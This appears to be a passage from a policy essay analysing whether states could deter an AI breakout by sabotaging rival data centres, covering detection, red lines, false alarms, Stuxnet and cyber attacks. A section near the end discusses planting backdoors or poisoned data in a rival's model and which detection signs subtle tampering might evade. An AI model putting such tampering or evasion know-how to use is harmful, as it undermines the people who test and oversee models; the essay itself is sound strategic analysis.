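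How much research AI can yet do alone is also in doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with 80 percent reliability with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has also found that models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

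These are good reasons to think that a fully autonomous recursion could not begin tomorrow. They are weaker evidence about how long it would last once it began, which is what matters if the agreement sets its limit at the start of the recursion. They also show how hard it would be for a slower state to time an attack. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that the rate of improvement on METR's tasks is robust but the level is much less so, since one plausible error could shift it by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the level doubles every four months, that is an error of nearly five months, which is longer than the breakout margin in the example.

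Even on the faster projections, a breakout from today's frontier might take most of a year, which would leave time for sabotage. A breakout from a frontier halted just short of full automation could be much shorter. In Gan's model, a leader that had stopped at the start of the capability scale would need about 18 months to finish, so a rival that needed 4 months to detect and respond would have about 14 months left. A leader that had stopped halfway would need only about 3 months, so the same rival would be about a month too late.

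For this reason, where an agreement draws its red line may matter as much as the speed of AI progress. Abecassis objects that waiting for a recursion is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". He would rather draw the line at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of chips in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja also see a use for earlier red lines with wider safety margins if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, though they would rely on inspections to make them enforceable. Both sides therefore support earlier red lines if a recursion would be fast, but they disagree on whether states should assume they will need them.

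### How long a government would take to respond

The evidence on response times is much thinner. Barnett and Scher warn that governments are slow and may not develop the means of sabotage quickly enough, but they do not estimate the delay. Response times in past crises have varied widely. Israel obtained photographs of a nuclear reactor under construction in Syria in March 2007 and bombed it about six months later. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba six days after learning of Soviet missiles there.

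In the worked example, the slower state has to respond in less than 4 months. It would miss the breakout if it took as long as Israel did in the Syrian case, but would have months left if it moved as fast as Kennedy did in the Cuban one. Neither case is a close match, though. Israel could take its time because the reactor was not yet running, and Syria had no nuclear weapons. Kennedy faced a nuclear power, but he chose a naval blockade over an attack, and he already had the ships. A government planning to sabotage data centres on a nuclear-armed rival's soil would probably want to deliberate for longer than Kennedy did, and it might first have to build the means to carry out the sabotage.

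Building the means of sabotage could take longer than any breakout. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which is mainly about American defences, observes that states usually need a very long time to modify the systems their strategic defence depends on. If AI greatly accelerated science and technology, a state might be unable to keep up with an adversary finding new ways to defeat those systems. A slower state would have the same problem with its means of sabotage, because the leader could use its better AI to find and repair weaknesses. The slower state would therefore have to prepare its attacks before the breakout began and keep them up to date for as long as the agreement lasted.

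### Preparing the attack and authorising it in advance

A state can prepare in advance to shorten both the time it takes to decide on an attack and the time it takes to carry one out. To attack sooner, it can map a rival's data centres and their power supplies, gain access to their networks, and keep suitable weapons ready. Delaney suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should also favour contingency plans, so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's project.

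A head of government could shorten the decision by authorising sabotage in advance, so that military commanders could attack as soon as they saw agreed signs of a breakout. A government could go further and let software launch a cyberattack by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which concerns dangerous AI in general rather than sabotage between states, describes intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. These steps can overlap, and automatic limits or precautionary shutdowns can act on a warning before people understand the problem.

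In the example where the leader needs only 3 months, preparing and pre-authorising the attack could make the threat workable. If the response took two weeks instead of 2 months, the first attack would come halfway through month 3, just before the leader finished. But the slower state would still have to delay the leader by 14 months, which would take four successful attacks instead of three.

Ordering the sabotage in advance, to begin when agreed signs appear, leaves less room for judgement. If those signs had a 1 percent chance of appearing by mistake in any month, a three-year agreement would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Each false alarm could start an attack on a nuclear-armed state that had kept its word. A head of government who still had to give the order might notice that the evidence came from a single doubtful source, or that the accused state had offered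 to let inspectors in.

The signs would be hard to choose because AI takes over research gradually, and Abecassis notes that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. He also worries that a leader could advance in steps so small that none clearly crosses the line. A careful leader could get very far if commanders had orders to wait for unmistakable proof, but ordinary research might provoke an attack if they could act on weaker signs. The more certainty a government demands, the longer detection takes, and this delay may use up the weeks it saved on the response.

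A quick response also leaves less time to negotiate. Delaney expects the milder steps of the escalation ladder to give the two sides that time, but orders to strike at once with everything available would skip those steps.

A government could reduce these drawbacks by authorising only mild, reversible sabotage in advance, such as interrupting a data centre's power supply, and keeping decisions about missiles for itself. If such an attack landed halfway through month 3 and delayed the leader by 2 months, the leader would finish in month 5 instead of month 3. A heavier attack could then arrive in month 4, after the government had taken its usual 2 months to consider it. If the alarm proved false in the meantime, the government could call off the heavier attack, and the leader would have lost some computing time. The leader might still retaliate, but it would have much less reason to start a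 war. This arrangement still depends on prompt detection, since a government that needs 2 months to recognise a breakout cannot stop one that is over in 6 weeks.

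## Whether a slower state would see the breakout in time

In the worked example, the slower state needs 2 months to recognise a breakout. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how the leader breaks out. It could build a secret data centre, which would leave physical traces. It could also begin forbidden work in a data centre that its rivals have watched for years, which may leave hardly any traces outside the building.

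### What a state can observe

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, such a site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling units for 1,000 chips could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and a cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. When Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

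Deliberate concealment makes a breakout harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and estimates that about a million of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips are unaccounted for. Power use might not reveal such a site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply without the public grid. A state might also build on the seabed, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that the hands-on maintenance a large training run needs would be extremely difficult there. Rivals would have the best chance of noticing an underwater project during construction, when it would need specialised pressure vessels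 and cable-laying ships.

A state can learn things from people that satellites can't show. It can recruit informants, watch where leading researchers work, and notice when they stop publishing. Stolen documents might show what a laboratory is training and why. But a smaller project employs fewer people who could talk.

The most telling sign of a recursion would be how the leader uses AI inside its own laboratories. When a company sells a new model, rivals can see roughly what the model can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that if the company keeps the model for its own research, the effects on the outside world may come much later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how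 they divide their computing power between uses. A rival with reliable figures on these could see a recursion coming. Without them, it might be unable to tell a data centre that serves customers from one that runs thousands of automated researchers.

### Arnold's four problems

Jason Ross Arnold's critique of MAIM in AI Frontiers gives four reasons to doubt that states could observe one another well enough. Physical signs may not reveal better algorithms, progress may be too fast for intelligence services to track, developers may spread their work over many sites, and spying may itself provoke a conflict.

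His main evidence on algorithms is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after using much less money and infrastructure than American frontier developers. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Hendrycks and colleagues had put more trust in hardware, citing a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores.

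Recent disclosures support Arnold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). His colleague Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. If an H100 sustains about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in nine or ten months, and a cluster of 100,000 could do so in one month. Frontier training therefore already fits into sites that a determined state might be able to hide.

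backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. One reply points out that McCandlish was speaking of most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. There is also a larger reason for caution. Training the final model is only one of the things a laboratory does with its chips. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in the whole of 2023. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Satellites can therefore still show which states would be able to break out soon. They are much less useful for showing that one has begun.

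They would be least useful if AI improved itself through software alone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a recursion in which the stock of chips barely grows, so the leader would not need new buildings or power lines. In many models, such a recursion keeps accelerating only if $r$, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, is above 1. Estimating $r$ properly requires data on how new algorithms perform at a fixed scale of training, which Davidson asks AI companies to publish. A foreign government would otherwise have to steal the data to know whether a rival's recursion was about to accelerate.

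A laboratory's public models are also a poor guide to what it has internally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that Anthropic's new charts included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, so a rival that judged the company by its products would have underestimated it.

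Arnold's worry about speed partly concerns the timing inequality, since no intelligence service could help against a breakout that lasted only days. But a slower breakout could go unrecognised for months. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Outsiders could see that OpenAI's products were improving, but they had to wait about nine months for this evidence, though foreign spies may have known earlier. A leader with a breakout time of 6 months could have started and finished in that period.

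Even a state with good access might not be able to tell whether a breakout was under way. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. A spy with a few stolen documents would probably be even less certain.

All this is harder when there are many laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States that develop frontier models, some with several sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted inspections could help if development became less centralised, but Arnold objects that such tools might not exist until progress has passed critical thresholds. The problem seems less severe while a breakout needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, since few organisations have that many. If the number needed falls, the slower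 state will have to watch more places and will see less at each.

The fourth problem is that a spy who copies a laboratory's internal messages to check for a breakout may also steal its algorithms. The leader cannot easily tell which the spy came for, and stolen algorithms would shorten the slower state's breakout time. If the leader responds by shutting out every spy, it also blocks reports that might have reassured its rival. Arnold recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, but that botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation.

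### Where to draw a red line

With a red line, the slower state knows what to look for. Abecassis sets three conditions for a useful red line. A rival must be unable to take the unwanted step without crossing the line, other states must be able to monitor the line, and they must be able to communicate it clearly.

A line at fully autonomous AI research comes close to meeting the first condition, if a recursion is the only quick route to superintelligence. That line would be much harder to monitor. A model trained to write better software will probably also get better at AI research, so a developer can improve that ability without a special project. Further training or better tools can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training, so a model that was safely below the line when inspectors tested it might cross it later.

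The leader could also cross such a line in small steps, a tactic known as "salami slicing" that worries Abecassis. Suppose that AI does 90 percent of a laboratory's research in March and that its share rises by 2 percentage points a month. By August the research is fully autonomous, but the leader has never done anything very different from what its rival tolerated the month before. The leader could also keep a few people to approve the AI systems' decisions and deny that it had crossed the line.

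A limit on training computation is easier to state and monitor, but better algorithms weaken it. Four of the proposed agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would ban training runs above a fixed size, ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. The training runs for most of this year's Claude models would be at most a tenth of the highest limit. McCandlish warns that a threshold of $10^{26}$ could miss some capable models, and Anthropic now recommends that regulation begin at $10^{25}$. A lower limit would catch more of the dangerous projects, but other states would also have to find smaller sites.

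Inspections would help with either kind of line. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a threat to sabotage a recursion is convincing only if the leader expects its rival to notice the recursion. If the rival would need inspectors to notice it, the threat is too weak to get the inspectors in. A state could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, unless the leader opened its laboratories. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented, and observes that states have reason to resist such blackmail. Other states would also have to examine very carefully any information they obtained this way.

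The objection is strong but not decisive, because the slower state could still attack on poor evidence. If the leading state feared a mistaken attack more than it feared revealing its secrets, it might admit inspectors to prevent such an attack. The slower state's leverage would then come from its willingness to attack without being sure that a breakout was under way, which would be a dangerous way to begin an agreement.

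Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that deterrence does not need exact red lines. They compare red lines to legal terms such as "reasonable", which constrain behaviour although no statute fully defines them. They accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work. In their view, a deliberately ambiguous line would be only a starting point, and continuing talks would clarify how each state would respond to particular developments. If the talks failed, the first steps on the escalation ladder would serve as a warning.

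Karl Mueller gives another argument for ambiguous threats in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An opponent that knows exactly where a line is can safely come right up to it, whereas a vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away. But Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities is the main danger, because it makes miscalculation more likely.

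Ambiguity and dialogue help with Abecassis's requirement that states communicate the line. They also help when the leader advances in small steps, since a state need not wait for it to cross an exact threshold. They help much less with monitoring. A court can apply a vague standard because it hears evidence from both sides first, but a government judging a secret project would rely mainly on its own spies, and any reassurance from the accused state would be hard to believe.

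### False alarms and missed breakouts

Arnold gives examples of a false alarm and a missed breakout. In the first, the United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud service. In the second, American spies might overlook a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first.

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how rare breakouts are. Suppose a slower state monitors leaders for 100 three-month periods, 5 of which contain a real breakout. Its monitoring catches 80 percent of the breakouts but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other 95 periods. On average, the state gets 4 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about 30 percent of its alarms are real. If it attacked on every alarm, it would be wrong more than twice as often as it was right, and it would still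 miss one breakout in five.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Breakouts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 1 |
| Monitoring catches every breakout | 5 | 9.5 | 34% | 0 |
| False alarms in 1% of other periods | 4 | 0.95 | 81% | 1 |
| Two independent sources must agree | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% | 1.8 |
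| Only 1 period in 100 contains a breakout | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% | 0.2 |

Catching every breakout makes alarms only slightly more trustworthy, because false alarms come from the many periods in which no breakout occurred. Reducing false alarms makes them far more trustworthy. The state could do this by waiting for a second source, such as an informant, to confirm what the satellites suggest, but it would then miss more breakouts and act later on the ones it caught. Waiting would also prevent fewer false alarms if both sources could make the same mistake, for example because the leader had planted the same false story with each.

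If the threat of sabotage worked well, breakouts would become rarer, as in the last row, and nearly every alarm would be false. A government might learn to ignore the alarms, and a leader that noticed this might be tempted to break out.

Whether to attack on such weak evidence depends on how bad each mistake would be. If an attack would succeed and the state has no better option, then with 30 percent of alarms real, it should attack when letting a breakout succeed would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as attacking a leader that had kept its word. With 7 percent, the figure is about 12. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence might think a missed breakout far worse than that, and so demand less proof before attacking.

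The leader can do the same calculation. If it kept its word for three years, it would still have about a 72 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm. If every alarm brought an attack, complying would do little to protect the leader, so it would have less reason to comply. To deter cheating, a threat has to make the leader much safer when it complies than when it cheats. The slower state could reduce this problem by responding to an alarm with questions or an inspection before taking any harsher step, as long as it had time and the leader cooperated.

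### Who sees better

How much the slower state can see depends partly on the leading state's political system. Arnold thinks China can observe American laboratories more easily than the United States can observe Chinese ones. He cites lax security at American laboratories and the Chinese government's far greater freedom to watch people on its own territory. Leading Chinese AI firms also have close ties to the state, which can require their help at any time. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. These researchers are possible sources for Beijing, although their nationality doesn't show whether any particular one is disloyal.

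A lot of information about American AI is also public. Anyone can read estimates of Anthropic's spending or look at OpenAI's loss curves. Some information about Chinese AI is available too. Chinese companies often release their models openly, and satellites made it possible to estimate the computing power at Horinger. But outsiders can't tell from a released model what its developer has kept back, and Arnold adds that China could spread false information to make itself look less advanced.

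The United States is currently ahead in AI, and China, which would need warning of a breakout more, probably has the better view of its rival's progress. This makes it easier for sabotage threats to substitute for equal breakout times. If China took the lead, the United States would have to detect a breakout in a more secretive country.

The advantage might also disappear when China needed it most. A government preparing a breakout could first move researchers to a closed site, stop companies from publishing, and tighten security. This sudden secrecy would be suspicious, but it would not prove that a breakout had begun, because a government might take the same precautions against theft or sabotage.

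### What a leader gives away by proving compliance

If spying is too unreliable, the slower state can ask the leader to prove that it is complying. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, explains why this takes more than better monitoring technology. In early 1963, negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled partly over the number of inspections. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley sees both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

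The same conflict arises with AI. Access that reassures a rival can also expose the leader's algorithms or weaknesses, but restricting it leaves doubts about compliance. Daley argues that better AI can make this worse because, although it helps inspectors detect cheating, it also helps them infer secrets from the records they see. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the 2025 collection, find the problem especially severe because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so monitoring would have to reach deep into a country's economic and military secrets.

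Under a sabotage regime, the leader has a further reason to be wary of inspections, because an inspector who learns how a data centre is cooled, powered and connected also learns how to disable it. The leader might accept this if it had already agreed to stay vulnerable. Otherwise, inspections that lowered the risk of a mistaken attack would also make it easier to carry out a deliberate one.

Daley also examines a more modest bargain, in which both countries give each other warning by declaring their largest training runs and accepting monitoring of them, but neither agrees to stop. He thinks this could appeal to both if neither expected a small lead to last. It would appeal much less to a leader that expected a decisive and lasting advantage, because the warning would help its rival take that advantage away.

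## How much delay cyber sabotage buys

In the worked example, the slower state has to delay the leader by 11 months, and three successful attacks are enough because each delays the leader by 4 months. Four months is a lot to expect from a cyberattack. The attacker might spoil a training run, damage chips, interrupt power or cooling, or make the leader doubt a finished model, but a rich developer could recover from most of these fairly quickly. The best evidence on how long such damage lasts comes from Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked uranium centrifuges in Iran.

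### What Stuxnet achieved

The United States and Israel aimed Stuxnet at the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed the attackers' intentions from the code. An early version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while the control room displayed recorded readings from normal operation. A version from 2009 ran the rotors too fast and, about a month later, slowed them almost to a stop.

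Langner thinks the attackers avoided wrecking the plant because mass breakage would have exposed the operation. He thinks they wanted the centrifuges to wear out early and Iran's engineers to blame themselves. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that this early version of Stuxnet attacked only a third of the machines in the section it targeted, which could have done a lot of damage without making the operators suspicious.

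Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated the damage from international inspectors' reports. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which is between 11 and 12 percent of the 8,692 installed at the peak. This is presumably where Abecassis gets a figure of 11 percent. It is a share of all the centrifuges at the plant, not of those Stuxnet could have affected, as Abecassis presents it. Langner knew of no information on how many control systems Stuxnet had infected. If it reached only the worst-hit section, which held 2,952 centrifuges, it broke about a third of those it could have affected.

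Even the link between Stuxnet and the broken centrifuges is an inference. Iran's centrifuges were an old, fragile design, and up to 10 percent failed in a normal year. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had the type of motor controls that Stuxnet targeted. Poor manufacturing was another possible cause, although it would not explain why the machines took so long to fail.

Estimates of the delay range from two years to almost nothing. The Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years, according to a 2012 New York Times report reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. Langner also estimates two years. In February 2011, Albright's institute concluded that the attack had delayed the centrifuge programme during 2010 but not the build-up of enriched uranium, according to a passage quoted in the Iran Times.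 Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence of any impact inconclusive and thinks the attack may have benefited Iran on balance. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won’t Work. Here’s Why* notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. A plant can lose two years of planned growth and still produce more uranium every year. Neither lost growth nor annual output shows how much later Iran could have had a bomb, which is the kind of delay that would matter in an AI breakout. It is fairly clear, though, that Stuxnet at most slowed the programme.

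Iran recovered quickly because it had spares. In the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner estimates that breaking every working machine at once would have set Iran back no longer than Stuxnet did. But Albright's institute thought Iran might have the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges, and by the institute's figures it had already used about 11,000.

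A campaign like this would be far too slow to stop a breakout. The early version was active by late 2007, about two years before the large losses. Langner infers that the attackers had first tested their software on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. Modest changes to the plant could have made the early version useless, and AI laboratories change their chips and software far more often than Iran changed Natanz. Langner finds that the attackers could not call Stuxnet off once it had infected the plant's controllers. A government that wanted to start mild sabotage on a first alarm, and stop if the alarm proved false, would need a tool it could control much better.

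Lennart Maschmeyer argues that attackers in all cyber operations want speed, intensity and control, but that improving any one of these usually weakens the other two (summarised in Aanonsen 2025, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*). Sabotaging a breakout would require all three. Jason Healey replies that repeated operations can have a cumulative effect, and that cyberattacks have looked weak partly because states have been unwilling to take bigger risks. A state that feared for its survival would presumably be less restrained. But as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI*, very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces.

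### What an AI project would lose

Developers regularly save a model's state during training, so after an attack they can restart from the last version they trust. They lose the work done since then and the time they spend finding the cause. Suppose an attacker corrupts a three-month training run after one month. If the developers notice within ten days and take two weeks to fix the problem, they lose a little over three weeks. If they notice only at the end, they lose about two and a half months. If the training data was corrupt from the start and they notice only at the end, they have no clean version to return to. They then lose about three and a half months, which is still less than the 4 months in the example.

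*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, argues that an attacker could hide such damage because laboratories are poorly secured and training often goes wrong without sabotage. Abecassis replies that developers track a model's performance closely during its main training, so they could plausibly notice interference long before training ends. Both may be right about different attacks. Severe damage would show up in the measurements. An attacker could instead do damage slight enough to look like bad luck, but this would usually delay the leader less, although the delays could add up if the damage misled researchers in many experiments.

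Once the developers found the tampering, they could check their other data and close the route the attacker had used, so the attacker would need a new one. There might also be very little training to sabotage. Barnett and Scher warn that if a dangerous capability needs only a little more training of an existing model, other states could find it very hard to get early warning and intervene.

Replacing damaged chips would take longer than redoing lost training, but the attacker would have to disable a very large share of the chips to cause a long delay. Gan's rule is that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power. The table applies this rule to the leader in the example, which has 2 months of work left when the first attack lands, assuming it cannot replace or repair any chips before it finishes.

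| Share of chips disabled | Remaining pace of research | Time needed for 2 months' work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 94% | 2.1 months | 4 days |
| 50% | 71% | 2.8 months | 25 days |
| 75% | 50% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 89% | 33% | 6 months | 4 months |
| 97.6% | 15% | 13 months | 11 months |

If an attack disabled the same share of the leader's chips as Stuxnet did of the centrifuges at Natanz, the slower state would gain four days. To gain four months, the attack would have to disable eight times that share and keep the chips out of use for half a year. The rule may understate the delay from such a large attack, because the remaining chips might be too few to train the model at all.

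But the leader could also take chips from other work, such as serving customers. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect that the leader could move training to other sites. Abecassis adds that the chips may be of different makes and belong to different companies, which would make it hard for one attack to reach them all. The operators could also cut the power before the damage spread.

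An attack on power or cooling can stop every chip at a site, but only until engineers restore the supply. A blackout at Natanz in 2021 may have done more lasting harm. Zetter explains in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that centrifuges have to slow down gradually and can break apart if they lose power abruptly. Chips have no spinning rotors, so after a sudden stop a training run would mainly lose the work done since its last saved state. The delay would be longer if the attack ruined equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers. Otherwise, to prolong the delay, the attacker would have to strike again after each repair, when the operators would be expecting it.

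A single cyberattack therefore seems more likely to delay the leader by weeks than by months. If each attack caused a one-month delay, the slower state in the example would need eleven successful attacks, or about one a month for a year, while the leader repaired each weakness it found. Cyber sabotage is more likely to work when breakout times are closer. Against a leader with a breakout time of 12 months, five such attacks would be enough.

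Theft could further reduce the delay that sabotage must cause. A commenter defending MAIM in response to Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a rival's model is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap between the two states. If the slower state stole a model that saved it 8 months of work, it would have to delay the leader by only 3 months instead of 11. But theft would do little to reassure a state that feared a loss of control, since it would help a second country towards superintelligence.

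### Doubt about a tampered model

The leader can replace chips and repeat a training run, but it may find it harder to be sure that nobody has tampered with the resulting model. An attacker might make a model perform badly, or plant hidden behaviour that serves the attacker and appears only in certain circumstances. Banerjee, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that poisoned training data can compromise a model without leaving obvious traces in it. Each model in a recursion helps to build the next, so a leader that discovered tampering in one might have to re-examine all its successors.

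Doubt can itself cause delay. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) recounts that when centrifuges at Natanz kept failing for no visible reason, Iran temporarily shut down large blocks of them and fired nuclear scientists. An attacker might be able to cause similar disruption in an AI project without changing the model. Suppose the slower state proved it had been inside the leader's network and claimed to have planted something in the leader's best model. The leader could hardly let that model run its research or its weapons until it had investigated, which might take weeks. If it decided to retrain the model from data it trusted, it could lose months.

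Such a claim would take little effort to make, but it might not work twice. A leader that had investigated one claim and found nothing would worry less about the next. A leader might ignore even the first claim if it was close to finishing and feared that a rival would overtake it.

Better tests would make false claims less effective. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes several signs of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase sets off. The model processes the trigger separately from the rest of the request to an unusual degree, and its answers become much less varied. Backdoored models also tend to leak the data that the attacker used to corrupt them. A leader could look for all these signs because it has full access to its own models. However, answers lose variety when a trigger produces a fixed response, so this sign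 might not reveal an attack that only made the model's judgement slightly worse.

Real tampering could also backfire on a slower state that feared a loss of control. If the leader missed the planted behaviour and went ahead, its superintelligence would be even less predictable.

### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender

Attackers can use AI to look for flaws in a laboratory's software, and Vićić and colleagues expect advances in generative AI to make hidden attacks easier. But defenders can also use AI to find and fix those flaws first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a large project might assign enough AI systems to this work to withstand even determined attacks by powerful states.

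How much delay cyber sabotage buys depends largely on who has the better AI and enough chips to run many copies of it. In a breakout, the leader would probably have the advantage in both. It could defend itself with unreleased models, while the slower state attacked with weaker ones.

The leader's defences would also, over time, block attacks that the slower state had prepared in advance. Suppose the slower state has ten separate ways into the leader's systems, and the leader's AI finds and closes a fifth of the remaining ones each month. After six months, fewer than three would be left on average, too few for the three attacks in the example. To maintain ten, the slower state would have to find two new ones every month. If the leader closed only a twentieth each month, about seven would still be open after six months.

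AI could also shorten the delay from each attack by helping the leader trace faults and rebuild damaged software. But a laboratory that handed its research to AI agents would give an attacker more systems to corrupt and have fewer people watching for anything strange. AI may well favour the attacker now, while security at most laboratories is still weak. Once a leader was using its strongest models to defend itself, AI would probably shorten the delay an attacker could impose.

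### Why a hidden attack may not deter

A hidden attack can delay the leader without changing its plans, because a leader that suspects a software fault will probably fix it and try again.

Vićić and colleagues analyse an exception, in which hidden sabotage persuades a state to give up. In their model, a state faces sanctions or some other penalty for as long as it continues a project. A rival secretly sabotages the project to make it look less likely to succeed. If the state suspects nothing, it may blame its own scientists and conclude that the project is not worth the penalty. But the more confident it becomes that its rival can do this, the less its failures discourage it. In the extreme case, the sabotage gains the rival nothing, but the rival has to continue because stopping would make the state even more determined.

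A failed trial lowers a leader's confidence in its method less if the leader suspects sabotage. Suppose a leader thinks its method has a 50 percent chance of being able to produce superintelligence. A trial of a good method fails 20 percent of the time, and a trial of a bad one fails 80 percent of the time. If a trial fails and the leader does not suspect sabotage, its confidence in the method falls to 20 percent. If it thinks there was a 50 percent chance that a saboteur would spoil the trial whatever the method, its confidence falls only to 40 percent. If it is certain that a saboteur spoiled the trial, its confidence stays at 50 percent, because it learns nothing about the method from the failure.

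To deter a breakout, the slower state has to convince the leader beforehand that sabotage could wreck the project. But if the leader goes ahead anyway, it will blame its failures on sabotage and be less inclined to give up.

Persuading the leader that the threat is real is difficult in any case. A state can show off its missiles without making them less useful, but if it shows a rival how it can enter their network, the rival will fix the vulnerability. Langner observes that the discovery of Stuxnet ended the operation, although it also showed the world what such weapons could do. A slower state might use up one attack as a demonstration and say it had others, but the leader would then search harder for them.

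Vićić and colleagues also cite a model in which a state learns which behaviour leads to attacks, even though nobody claims responsibility, because the attacks consistently follow that behaviour. A leader might learn this way if its training runs failed every time they exceeded an agreed limit. It would need to see several such failures, which is possible over years of minor violations but unlikely in a single breakout.

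## How much delay physical attack buys

A physical attack can delay an AI project for longer than a cyberattack because the developer has to replace what it has lost. The attacker could target the data centres, the power plants and lines that supply them, or the factories that make their chips. Missiles and drones are the obvious weapons, but Delaney also imagines a state covertly hiring criminals in the rival country to cut fibre-optic cables, damage grid connections or even blow up a data centre.

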